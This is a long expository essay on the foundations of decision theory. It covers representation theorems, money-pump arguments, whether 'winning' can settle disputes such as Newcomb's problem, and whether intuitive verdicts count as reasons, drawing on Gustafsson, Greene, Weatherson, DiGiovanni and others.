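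It is hard to see why rationality would require complete preferences. Someone might be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music, and remain unable to after the law firm adds $100 to its offer. If they were indifferent between the careers, the $100 would have decided the matter. Instead they have no ranking, and this does not seem irrational. Wedgwood allows that such a person might still maximise expected utility if utility measures something real in people's minds, as some philosophers think, although the theorem could not prove that they do.

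*Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness, transitivity and Independence by arguing that people who break them can be led through trades that leave them worse off for certain. If the argument works, it justifies the axioms without relying on how plausible they seem.

Even if every axiom is secure, a theorem about preferences may not establish much about the beliefs and desires behind them. In 2000 Lyle Zynda showed that the same preferences fit more than one account of what the person believes. If we can represent someone's preferences with ordinary credences, *p*, we can represent them equally well with different degrees of belief, *b* = 9*p* + 1, which run from 1 to 10. For a fair coin, *b* is 5.5 for heads, 5.5 for tails and 10 for "heads or tails", so these degrees of belief do not add up as probabilities must. But if we also replace *p* with (*b* − 1)/9 in the formula for valuing options,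 every option keeps its place in the ranking. We therefore cannot tell from the person's preferences which of the two sets of beliefs they have.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems therefore cannot provide a foundation for decision theory. The theorems show that we can describe certain people as if they maximised expected utility, but decision theorists want to show that people should maximise it using their actual credences and desires. The man whose bets on a coin did not match his beliefs could satisfy the axioms without maximising expected utility by his actual credences.

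Defending the axioms also requires saying what "prefer" means. Wedgwood imagines defining it so that people prefer whichever option they expect to make them more money on average. As long as their credences obey the laws of probability, their preferences will then automatically satisfy transitivity and Independence. But people who buy home insurance expect to lose money on average, and buying it is often rational. Preferences in this sense obey the axioms but are a poor guide to rational choice. A representation theorem can help justify a decision theory only if "prefer" has a meaning on which the axioms are plausible and choosing what one prefers is rational.

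## Can avoiding losses or earning more replace intuitions as the test?

Axioms and verdicts both depend on what people find plausible, so decision theorists would like a test that doesn't. One promising test is whether following a theory leads someone to lose money for nothing. People who disagree about Independence or Newcomb's problem can still agree that it is foolish to pay for something they could have kept for free.

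### The dean's three contracts

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic who has a job offer from a corrupt dean. Three contracts are on the desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because a better title is worth $500. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. They start with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap:

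1. They pay $20 to swap A for C.
2. They pay $20 to swap C for B.
3. They pay $20 to swap B for A.

Each time they get a contract they prefer, but they end up with their original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the process.

The obvious reply is that a sensible person would foresee this. Suppose the academic knows that the dean will make these three offers and will stop if they refuse one. They can reason backwards from the last offer. They would accept it, so accepting the second offer would lead them back to A, while refusing the second would leave them with C. They prefer C, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets them C for $20, a price they are willing to pay.

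Gustafsson answers with a different set of offers, which the academic again knows in advance:

1. The dean offers to let them keep A for $20 and make no more offers.
2. If they refuse, the dean offers B in exchange for A, with no fee.
3. If they refuse again, the dean offers C in exchange for A, with no fee.

Anyone who refuses all three offers keeps A for nothing, but this time foresight leads the academic to lose $20. They foresee that they would accept the third offer, because they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A at a cost of $20, and they pay the $20.

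An earlier money pump worked against people with foresight, but it relied on the assumption that they would still trust their own rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) call this assumption implausible in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The new offers avoid it because each choice supported by the backward reasoning ends the negotiation.

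### Is the loss a sign of irrationality?

A series of trades that loses money can still be worth making. A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay about whether any decision theory is the correct one, describes someone who buys a luxury sedan for $10,000 on Monday. They trade it for a Harley-Davidson on Tuesday and the Harley for a sports car on Wednesday, paying $5 each time, then sell the sports car for $9,995 on Thursday. For the $15 they lose overall, they get to drive three vehicles.

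Gustafsson can agree that this person did nothing wrong, because he defines outcomes to include everything the person cares about. But if every difference made two outcomes distinct, the academic could say that "A when I could have had it for free" is a different outcome from A, and no choice would break an axiom. Gustafsson therefore treats outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires judging what it is rational to care about, so the argument still depends partly on intuition.

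The academic could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit such a resolute person, but argues that rationality does not require people to be resolute. On this view, rationality applies to each action separately, and by refusing the last offer the academic would be turning down a contract they prefer.

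Brian Hedden's work suggests that judging each moment separately is also a problem for the money pump argument. Hedden argued in 2015 that a person's past and future selves matter to a decision only as part of its circumstances. When the academic hears the first offer, they cannot make their later self refuse B, so paying $20 is their best option. If we judge each moment separately, the loss may be a bad joint result of choices that need not be mistakes, like the prison terms of two prisoners who both confess.

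Gustafsson agrees that paying the $20 is rational given the academic's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their circularity is the only reason the academic cannot rely on keeping A for free. He adds that if some preferences would force a person to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, since being rational should not depend on being lucky enough never to meet a corrupt dean. This answers people who say that money pumps never happen. It doesn't fully answer Hedden, who can deny that the academic is irrational even after meeting the dean.

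Anthony DiGiovanni objects that a costly pattern of choices does not show what is wrong with any one of the preferences behind it. The academic could stop the dean by reversing any one of the three preferences. To choose which, they have to decide how much a title is worth, and the lost money doesn't help them decide that. Gustafsson need not disagree, since he claims only that the three preferences do not fit together.

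### Pumping Allais

Gustafsson uses the same method against Allais's choices. Suppose someone prefers D, a 10% chance of $5 million, to C, an 11% chance of $1 million, but would also prefer a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. They own D, which pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on the other 90 tickets.

A dealer asks for $20 to leave them alone. If they refuse, the dealer will find out whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven and, if it is, offer them $1 million for D. They know they would accept, because by then D would give them only a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Refusing to pay would therefore turn D into C, and since they prefer D, they pay. They could have kept D for free by refusing both offers. Gustafsson also has a more complicated pump that works without the extra assumption about the certain million.

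A defender of Allais can answer that the $20 buys protection from a later choice that the person now thinks is bad, just as people pay for savings accounts that they cannot easily withdraw from. The pump does show that someone with Allais's preferences can foresee disagreeing with their later self, even though they will learn nothing that they did not plan for. Someone who maximises expected utility does not have this problem, but whether it is irrational to have it is close to what Savage and Allais were originally disputing.

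The argument for complete preferences needs a further assumption. Someone who cannot rank a law career against a music career might swap law plus $100 for music, and then music for law alone. But they are not required to make either swap. Gustafsson concedes that this would be a poor way to exploit anyone, because they may stop after the first swap. He relies on the principle that if a series of choices is irrational, there must be something irrational in the choices or in the preferences or beliefs behind them. A person with incomplete preferences can also avoid the loss by remembering what they gave up and refusing to swap back to a worse version of it.

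### "Winning isn't enough"

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) accept that it is bad to choose a series of actions that is certain to turn out worse than another. They deny that avoiding such choices, or any other kind of good performance, can settle what to believe or do. They wrote for people who choose between decision theories by asking which one "wins", and they consider four things "winning" might mean.

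Avoiding losses might mean avoiding dominated strategies, those that are certain to do worse than some alternative. Suppose one person thinks a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and another thinks it has a 99% chance. A ticket costs $60 and pays $100 if the coin lands heads. The first person refuses it and the second buys it, and neither has accepted a certain loss. The test allows both beliefs, however strange the second may be. It even allows people to have no precise probabilities, as long as they choose carefully among the plans their vague beliefs permit. A money-pump argument shows at most that people should act as if they had some set of probabilities and utilities. It doesn't show which set, or that they should make decisions by calculating with it.

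Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Some learning methods provably approach the best possible results if people can try strategies often enough and see how each turns out. But Clifton and DiGiovanni work on the long-term effects of advanced AI, where nobody can observe most of the results they care about and one disaster might rule out a second attempt. A guarantee that assumes unlimited attempts therefore offers little help with a decision people can make only once.

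Success most naturally means having worked well in the past. People who trust their gut feelings about others' characters often turn out to be right, but few would conclude that they should trust their gut feelings about the stock market. Past success is a reason to reuse a method only if whatever made it work is still present. To judge that, people need beliefs about how the method works, and supporting those beliefs only with more past success starts a regress.

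Finally, people sometimes say that a method performs well when they mean that it recommends what already seemed right. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that this is not a measure of results. If we judge acts by their consequences, the fact that a rule recommends a certain act cannot by itself count for or against the rule. Performance in this sense also cannot replace intuitions as the test, because it depends on them.

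Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people also need principles that are not about performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, or the principle of treating symmetrical possibilities as equally likely. People accept such principles because they find them compelling on reflection. When these principles do not settle a question, Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgment.

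### What readers replied

Two readers asked who the argument was against, since hardly anyone believes that avoiding dominated strategies settles every decision. Clifton and DiGiovanni answered that they had often heard people ask which theory performs best as if the question had a clear meaning. The readers are right that a test can be useful without settling everything. For example, a money pump that rules out circular preferences is useful even if it allows many other preferences.

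Another reader argued that comparing whole plans rules out more than Clifton and DiGiovanni suggest. To adapt the reader's example, suppose a donor cannot tell whether a cause does more good than harm, and a new report is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The donor could give $1,000 either way, or give $2,000 if the report is favourable and nothing if it is not. The expected donation is the same, but under the second plan the money goes to the cause only when there is more reason to think it does good. So the second plan seems better, even if the donor still has no idea whether the cause is good overall.

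DiGiovanni replied that the example compares two plans that both involve getting the report, and does not show that either is better than ignoring the cause and doing something else, since research may have side effects that are just as hard to assess. The reader largely accepted this. The example still shows that we can be uncertain about each individual act without being uncertain about every plan.

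A reader also defended talk of winning because it helps people notice which outcomes are really possible. A payoff table for Newcomb's problem includes an outcome in which someone takes both boxes and finds the million, but a good predictor makes that outcome rare. The reader thought the point was even clearer when the boxes are transparent, which is the hardest case for the idea that rational people should end up richer.

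### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In this version, the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing. The prizes, the rule for filling the boxes and the predictor's 99% accuracy are the same as before. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers take part, and each makes the same choice whatever they see.

| | Sees the million | Sees an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
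| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

On average, one-boxers earn 90 times as much as two-boxers, but two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers whose boxes have the same contents. Nobody disputes these figures, so the disagreement must be about which comparison matters.

CDT favours taking both boxes here, just as it did when one box was opaque. EDT also favours both boxes here, because an agent who can see the million learns nothing more about it from their choice. FDT favours taking one box. Schwarz calls that advice insane, since an agent who follows it leaves $1,000 behind despite seeing both prizes.

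Caspar Oesterheld has argued that settling on a measure of performance is probably about as hard as settling on a decision theory. There is no agreed measure, and it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a theory that does well by it. The two versions of Newcomb's problem show how:

| Measure | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Theory it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person would get from each choice, with the contents of the boxes fixed | Two boxes | Two boxes | CDT |
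| Average winnings after each choice, among people with the same information | One box | Two boxes | EDT |
| Average winnings of everyone who takes part, grouped by what they are disposed to do | One box | One box | FDT |

Choosing one of these measures nearly settles which theory a theorist will accept. If they choose it only because it gives the answer they wanted about the boxes, they are still relying on that verdict.

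*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further, concluding that there is probably no fact about which theory is best, any more than there is about programming languages. It lists eight ways to make the question precise, such as asking how people would do if a miracle changed their choice at the last moment, or which programmers would produce the most successful agents. One commenter replied that people who worked with metals and dyes before modern chemistry might have said the same about theories of matter, and would have been wrong. Oesterheld's claim is compatible with either view, since a hard question may or may not have an answer.

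### When followers of EDT end up poorer

Defenders of EDT have often asked two-boxers why they aren't rich. This question is awkward for them when the boxes are transparent, because followers of EDT then usually leave with $1,000 too. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) gives a case in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of a causal theory.

A player sees how a fair coin landed and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who cannot see the coin hears this and guesses how it landed. Before the game, the demon has also predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would announce after heads and after tails. The demon guesses at random if the announcement is a surprise or gives no information about the coin. The player's winnings are:

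| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every plausible theory favours "Up". After tails, if the player says "Down", the demon has almost certainly predicted it and will work out that the coin landed tails, so the player gets 44. If the player says "Up", the demon has almost certainly predicted that too and has to guess at random, so the player gets 40 or 28, an average of 34. EDT therefore favours "Down". But a player who says "Down" after tails also reveals how the coin landed when they say "Up" after heads, and then gets only 40. Over many games they average 42.

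Gallow's version of causal decision theory compares how much better each option does than its alternative, assuming the agent chooses that option. After tails, it favours "Up". If the demon predicted "Up", then "Up" yields 34 and "Down" yields 22. If the demon predicted "Down", then "Down" is only slightly better, at 44 to 40. A player who always says "Up" reveals nothing, so the four results in the "Up" rows are equally likely and average 127.

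If the prize of 400 were reduced to 50, followers of Gallow's theory would average 39.5 and followers of EDT would still average 42, so EDT's followers would become the richer group. But players can win that prize only after heads, when both theories recommend "Up", so it has no bearing on the choice where the theories differ.

Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently support it by pointing to who ends up richer, because EDT itself leaves out the considerations that decide the matter. This does not refute EDT, and Weatherson leaves open whether the argument can support theories like FDT that evaluate more than the choice at hand.

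### Testing theories like medicines

The best case for measuring success is Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), which treats decision theory as an experimental science carried out in thought. Greene wants decision theorists to vary one factor, hold the others fixed and see who gets what they value, just as a pharmacologist varies the treatment and sees who recovers.

The approach was inspired by Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory, they have no reason to prefer either answer, so they should pick at random and win half the time. In practice, a large majority say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that whichever rule works best in such games is rational, even if no one can derive it from axioms.

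Greene argues that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what an experiment should vary. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always adds $1,000. If we instead give people different decision theories before the predictor examines them, those whose theory recommends taking one box tend to get the $1 million, whether or not they can see into the boxes. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone who thinks that only causes matter can still favour taking one box.

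Greene prefers to vary the theory. People may fail because they have false beliefs, limited abilities or bad luck, but it would be odd if being rational also held them back. So among people with the same beliefs, abilities and luck, those who do best should be the most rational. Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being likely to take one box, whatever their reasons, so Greene also rejects the reply that it rewards irrationality.

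In a fair test, the agents' beliefs must match the real chances, they must have unlimited ability to calculate, and their rewards must not depend on which theory they follow as such. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, their deaths are not evidence against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who took a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is worse than a placebo.

These rules also favor smoking in the Smoking Lesion. Neither smoking nor following a theory that permits it causes the lesion, so a smoker who quit would lose some pleasure without preventing cancer. Greene reached this result without assuming the usual verdict, and the approach explains why the case differs from Newcomb's problem, where the agent's theory can affect the prediction. The approach therefore has some of the independent motivation that a list of verdicts lacks.

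But the results depend on when the experiment begins. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory could not have influenced it. Greene accepts that a comparison of winnings would then test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality. Someone facing the boxes might therefore need to know when the forecast was made before choosing.

Earlier theories of this kind have similar trouble with timing. David Gauthier proposed acting on plans that it would have been best to adopt earlier, but did not say how much earlier. Under Edward McClennen's theory, people should keep resolutions they have made, which doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor after the boxes are filled. Under Christopher Meacham's, they should follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. Without evidence, they would not know whether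 the forecast was still to come, and on a causal reading the best strategy depends on the probability that it was. With the usual prizes and a nearly perfect predictor, they should take both boxes under Meacham's theory if that probability is below 0.1%. Greene finds none of these theories entirely satisfactory, and suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

A two-boxer can also object to comparing theories rather than acts. By the time they see the boxes, they can choose an act but cannot change which theory they had when the predictor examined them. Greene answers that rationality should not be a handicap. Many people find this plausible, but it is itself an intuition. Still, it is about rationality in general, so people can assess it without first deciding what to do about the boxes.

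### What would an engineer build?

Schwarz considers a more practical version of the test, in which an engineer wants to build an agent that will do as well as possible over its lifetime. The engineer has a reason to give the agent FDT if it will often meet people who reward cooperative dispositions, and a reason not to if it will meet someone who punishes followers of FDT. Greene would exclude the punisher as unfair, but the engineer can't ignore the punisher if they expect the agent to meet one.

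It also depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose the two psychological twins each consider a year in prison for the other as bad as a year for themselves. If one twin stays silent, they serve a total of 2 years if the other also stays silent and 8 if the other confesses. If one confesses, they serve a total of 8 years if the other stays silent and 10 if the other also confesses. Silence is now better whatever the other does, so CDT recommends it. Schwarz would therefore build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such cases practically never arise in a world like ours.

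In a 2019 comment, Schwarz accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT on average across a population, but preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. By that measure CDT generally does better, since its followers always take the visible $1,000. Schwarz added that there was no way to prove to an opponent that this was the better test.

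## Is an intuitive verdict a reason, or only a clue to reasons?

If no measure of success can settle which decision theory is right, people have to rely partly on what they find compelling. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept this for principles such as Occam's razor. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that it is not arbitrary to deny the same standing to a verdict such as "Stay silent if your twin is in the other cell".

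He imagines a friend who spent the weekend playing a new dice game at a casino. The friend could not work out the odds but found it obvious that they should play, and so concluded that the winning outcomes must be likely. This is backwards, because the odds should determine whether to play. The friend could have given a better answer. Suppose the game costs $1 and pays $3 if a die lands on an even number. The friend knows nothing that favours any side, so each side gets a probability of 1/6, and playing gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average.

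DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists reason like the first friend when they adopt a theory because it recommends smoking in the Smoking Lesion or cooperating with a twin.

### From verdicts to reasons

His argument has five steps:

1. A reason for an act is a consideration about the situation that makes the act worth choosing.
2. The verdict that you should do A is a claim that you have decisive reasons to do A.
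3. So if anything justifies the verdict, those reasons do.
4. The fact that the verdict seems right is not one of those reasons, so it adds no justification of its own.
5. We should therefore use verdicts only to discover possible reasons, and then ask how compelling each reason is in itself.

A reason in this sense can concern a single case, such as "My twin will certainly do whatever I do", and need not be a general principle. The argument counts against reflective equilibrium as most people understand it, because that method lets verdicts and principles justify each other. DiGiovanni does not object to going back and forth between verdicts and principles in search of reasons.

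In the Smoking Lesion, the reason behind the verdict seems to be that choosing well is not a matter of "managing the news". In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the reason for staying silent seems to be that your twin's choice will match yours, although you cannot cause it to. But staying silent for that reason looks like managing the news too. Someone who only wanted a formula that returned both verdicts could stop once they found one. DiGiovanni would have them decide which of the two reasons they still accept, and they might come to favour managing the news. FDT offers a way to avoid this conflict by treating the agent as an algorithm that both twins run, but he wants grounds for believing that the agent is such an algorithm, besides the verdict this view delivers.

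### Pascal's mugging

The method makes more difference in Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger offers a tiny chance of an enormous good. In DiGiovanni's version, you are about to give $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation when a stranger, who has proved to you that everything they say is true, asks for the money instead. In return, they will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it lands on seven, turn the whole accessible universe into a utopia. Most people think you should refuse.

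Suppose the donation would save one life and the utopia would be as good as saving 10²⁰ lives. If utility is proportional to the number of lives saved, refusing has an expected utility of 1 and paying has an expected utility of 10²⁰/10¹², or 100 million, so maximising expected utility means paying.

One way to avoid paying is to put an upper limit on utility. For example, we could give saving *n* lives a utility of

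*u*(*n*) = *nB*/(*n* + *B*)

where *B* is the limit. When *n* is small, *u*(*n*) is almost equal to *n*, so refusing is still worth about 1. The table shows what paying is worth with two different dice. The last column gives the chance of saving eight billion people that would be exactly as good as saving one billion for certain.

| Limit (*B*) | Paying, trillion-sided die | Paying, million-sided die | Equally good chance of saving eight billion |
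|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 100 trillion | 12.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 1,000 | 56.25% |
| 500,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.5 | 99.96% |

A limit of one billion gives the intuitive verdict about the trillion-sided die, but it still implies that you should pay if the die has a million sides. If that seems wrong too, you can lower the limit to 500,000. But then you would be changing your view of what lives are worth to get the right answer about a die, because you must now prefer saving one billion people for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving eight billion.

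DiGiovanni thinks we should start by asking what makes a life or a utopia valuable, and whether a utopia could be a trillion times better than saving one life. Someone who concludes that it could not has a reason to refuse the mugger, and would have that reason even if nobody had thought of the case. He also mentions an argument by Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs that maximising the expectation of an unlimited utility function breaks a form of the sure-thing principle, a relative of Savage's P2. This argument also supports a limit on utility without relying on the mugger case.

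If none of these reasons survives scrutiny, DiGiovanni says he might still refuse but would have to admit that refusing was irrational. He thinks real muggings are different, partly because paying would encourage more of them.

DiGiovanni's criticism assumes that utility measures how much we value outcomes. If utilities only summarise preferences, your refusal to pay helps determine your utilities, and you make no mistake by inferring them from it. DiGiovanni rejects this summary view of utility, but anyone who holds it can reject his diagnosis of this case.

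### One verdict, two possible reasons

Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that we are clueless about whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The argument is that both gifts have long-term consequences that we cannot weigh without making arbitrary judgments. Mogensen could not say what was wrong with this argument, but found its conclusion unacceptable and so was inclined to infer that one of its premises is false.

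DiGiovanni shares the verdict that the malaria charity is better, and looks for the reason behind it. One possible reason is that its total expected consequences are better, but Mogensen's own argument makes this hard to believe. Another is that the consequences we can assess are better, and that we may set the others aside. DiGiovanni finds the second reason more defensible, but it weakens the case for projects meant to improve the distant future, because most of their intended benefits are of the kind we would set aside. A donor who keeps the verdict without asking what supports it could easily miss this implication.

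### Don't principles also rest on seeming true?

People accept verdicts because they seem true, which is also why they accept the principle that you should prefer A to B if A would certainly cause better consequences. DiGiovanni answers that a verdict implies that there are reasons behind it, whereas the idea of a reason doesn't imply a deeper reason. Some reasons do need further support. For example, if you donate because the expected benefit is positive, you have to defend the probabilities you used. But he sees no need for the chain of reasons to go on forever.

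The philosopher Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, which seems to support relying on intuitive verdicts. His *Moral Knowledge* states the principle that it is reasonable, other things being equal, to assume that things are the way they appear. If you seem to see a table, you need no further argument to be justified in believing that a table is there. Likewise, if it seems to you that you should refuse the mugger, you have some justification for believing that you should. DiGiovanni accepts the table example but replies that seeing a table, unlike judging that you should refuse the mugger, is not a claim to have reasons for something else.

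This reply is too quick, because a reason for doing something can differ from a reason for believing that you should do it. If a doctor tells you to take a pill, the pill's effects make it worth taking, not the doctor's advice. But the advice can justify your belief that you should take it, even if you never find out how it works. The first four steps of DiGiovanni's argument show that an intuition is not a reason for the act, but they leave open whether it is evidence that such reasons exist.

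DiGiovanni can answer that we trust doctors because they are reliable, and that verdicts would have to be reliable too. His *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* distinguishes between using an intuition to predict something and using it to express how compelling we find a norm. A chess grandmaster's feeling that White is winning, unlike a beginner's, is good evidence because years of wins and losses have trained it. An intuition of the second kind might express how compelling we find the norm against giving different probabilities to outcomes when we know of no relevant difference between them. DiGiovanni thinks it is a category error to ask whether such an intuition is reliable, because it does not predict anything.

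The judgment that you should not shove a man in front of a trolley could be of either kind. Someone who makes it might be predicting that further thought would reveal a deeper difference between this case and diverting the trolley. DiGiovanni thinks that arguments like Singer's and Greene's plausibly undermine that prediction. Or the person might mean that shoving is wrong even if there is no deeper difference. DiGiovanni has little sympathy for this view because it leaves the verdict without a reason.

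The distinction explains why principles don't need a track record, but it works less well if there are truths about rationality that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. DiGiovanni concedes in a footnote that for people who believe in such truths, expressing how compelling a norm seems is supposed to amount to predicting the normative truth. Nobody gets feedback about that truth, whether the intuition concerns a principle or a verdict, so if the lack of feedback discredits verdicts, it should discredit principles too. The objection that principles also rest on seeming true therefore still applies for anyone who believes in such truths, though someone who denies them can use DiGiovanni's distinction to answer it.

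### Reasons that nobody can state

Intuitive verdicts might reliably predict what our reasons support, even if we can't assume that they do. A strong feeling that you should cooperate with your twin could be a response to reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni accepts that we are probably missing some reasons, but doubts that we can infer from our verdicts which side the missing reasons favour.

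DiGiovanni doubts that people get much feedback on intuitions they cannot explain. People often have a verdict about a case and soon discover an obvious reason for it, so they get plenty of practice with reasons that are easy to state. But he cannot think of many intuitions that remained mysterious after years of thought and then turned out to reflect a good reason. Allais's choices are not an example, because Allais could already say that a prudent person cares about certainty. Buchak published a book-length theory of those choices six decades later, but DiGiovanni counts a reason as easy to state even if formalising it takes much longer.

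Mathematicians offer a better example. They accepted proofs in Euclid long before any logic could account for them, and their verdicts followed rules that nobody could yet state. But they could catch mistakes, since a bad proof may lead to a theorem with counterexamples. People who think about Newcomb's problem have no comparable check.

A commenter on *When Intuitions Are Useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that we cannot calibrate intuitions, because we do not need them wherever we have another standard to check them against. Another asked why we could not calibrate them there and then use them in other contexts. Researchers could find people whose quick answers to probability puzzles are usually right, and ask them about Newcomb's problem. But one-boxers and two-boxers can be equally good at probability, so it is unclear whether skill at such puzzles would carry over. DiGiovanni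 says he would take seriously a well-designed study of how well people predict missing reasons, but he has never seen anyone cite one.

Such a study would also need a demanding standard. *The "unreliability" of epistemic intuitions* points out that critics who call intuitions unreliable usually mean that they are untrustworthy, and an intuition can be right more often than wrong and still be untrustworthy.

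So verdicts can be evidence of unstated reasons, as they were in mathematics, but decision theorists have not shown that theirs are good evidence. DiGiovanni puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they are, while Galan Tames (2018) puts it on anyone who denies it. *Intuitions about Cases and Principles* defends reflective equilibrium on the grounds that we should give some credence to whatever seems plausible. It argues that verdicts can seem as plausible as principles and that we have no reason at the outset to think verdicts are systematically unreliable, so the two deserve equal weight, other things being equal. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could both accept this, but each would then have to explain why the other's verdict deserves less weight when it seems just as plausible to those who hold it.

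### Cases against principles

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how to weigh intuitions about cases against intuitions about principles. In a chapter of *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (2015), Howard Nye argues that cases can only suggest principles or clarify their content. He imagines an English aristocrat who beats his peasants for trivial reasons but treats other aristocrats with great care. On reflection, the aristocrat finds it very plausible that someone's parents, education and manners have no bearing in themselves on whether it is wrong to hurt them. But he explains that "Rawls said that I could work from both ends", and he keeps the principle that gentlemen deserve better because it fits his many firm intuitions about particular beatings.

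The example is a little unfair to Rawls, who excluded judgments from people with something to gain. But a prejudice can be just as firm in people who gain nothing from it, so excluding those judgments doesn't solve the problem. General principles may have the same problem as verdicts about cases. "Gentlemen deserve better" is a general principle, and Nye's aristocrat still finds it somewhat plausible after thinking about what it means. DiGiovanni avoids this difficulty by contrasting verdicts with reasons instead of the particular with the general.

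An obvious objection to both is that a principle's content includes what it implies about cases, so a principle that implies something false about one case is false. Harman (2015), in *Is it Reasonable to "Rely on Intuitions" in Ethics?*, defends using claims about cases as counterexamples in this way and thinks it deeply misleading to call this "relying on intuitions". The premise of such an argument is that a certain act is wrong, rather than that someone has an intuition about it.

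Nye allows that a case can count against a principle by clarifying what the principle means. Suppose you believe that you never have to do more because other people have failed to do their share. Two children are drowning, one near you and one near a stranger, who walks away. You save the first child and ruin your $200 shoes. Saving the second would also ruin your $200 jacket. Your principle allows you to leave the second child to drown. Once you see that following it means treating a small unfairness to you as more important than a child's life, the principle itself looks petty.

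Nye contrasts this with the principle that you must prevent serious harm if you can do so with relatively little sacrifice. This principle implies that you should send $200 to aid organisations instead of spending it on luxuries. Many people dislike that implication, but Nye thinks it doesn't make the principle any less plausible in itself.

The Psychopath Button plays the same role for CDT as the second child does for the principle about fair shares. It shows that choosing by your present credences may require you to ignore the evidence your act would give you about its own effects, which seems to be a flaw in the rule and not only in its answer. Newcomb's problem is less helpful. A two-boxer who thinks about the money already in the box finds dominance more compelling, while a one-boxer thinks the case shows what is wrong with dominance. So the objection survives, since an implication can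 count against a principle by changing how plausible we find the principle itself, but Nye's test may give different people different results.

The last objection is that some verdicts are more certain than any principle. Galan Tames mentions a doctor who kidnaps a pedestrian and takes their organs to save five patients. Most people are surer that this is wrong than of any moral theory. McMahan, in *Moral Intuition*, suggests that someone who distrusts their beliefs about abortion might start from related moral beliefs they hold more confidently.

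DiGiovanni can accept much of this, because he allows reasons about particular cases. The pedestrian would die without having agreed to it, and that is a compelling reason whether or not we can turn it into a rule without exceptions. When a verdict is this certain, we can usually point to such a reason, and much of our certainty may come from it. The objection has less force when someone has examined and rejected every reason they can think of. They may still feel certain that they should refuse the mugger, but they are betting that there is a reason they have missed.

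People can trust intuitions in general without trusting all of them. Huemer (2008) notes in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that people often associate ethical intuitionism with common-sense morality, but he accepts the "Repugnant Conclusion", on which a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. According to Galan Tames, Huemer thinks people find this conclusion so hard to believe because of several distorting influences. Not everyone thinks such explanations justify ignoring intuitive verdicts altogether. Mukerji (2014), in *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs*, rejects three common arguments for giving them no weight, those from disagreement, the effects of wording and debunking explanations.

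### Arguing for one box without the verdict

DiGiovanni gives several examples of arguments that do not depend on verdicts, though he does not fully endorse them all. One comes from Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). Spohn had been "an ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but in this paper he argues that even followers of CDT should take one box.

Spohn begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, but the scan will be over by noon, so you will then have no reason to drink. You can foresee this, which makes it hard to form the intention tonight.

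Spohn's solution is to treat the decision and the act as separate events. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the result of the scan and, later, the drinking. He therefore compares decisions by all their effects, and deciding to drink brings $10,000 and an afternoon of illness. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink.

Spohn applies the same model to Newcomb's problem. If your decision comes early enough to influence a predictor who is 99% reliable, then deciding on one box is worth $990,000 and deciding on both is worth $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here they measure what the decision causes. Ellery Eells had assumed instead that an earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction. Spohn agrees that on that assumption you should take both boxes.

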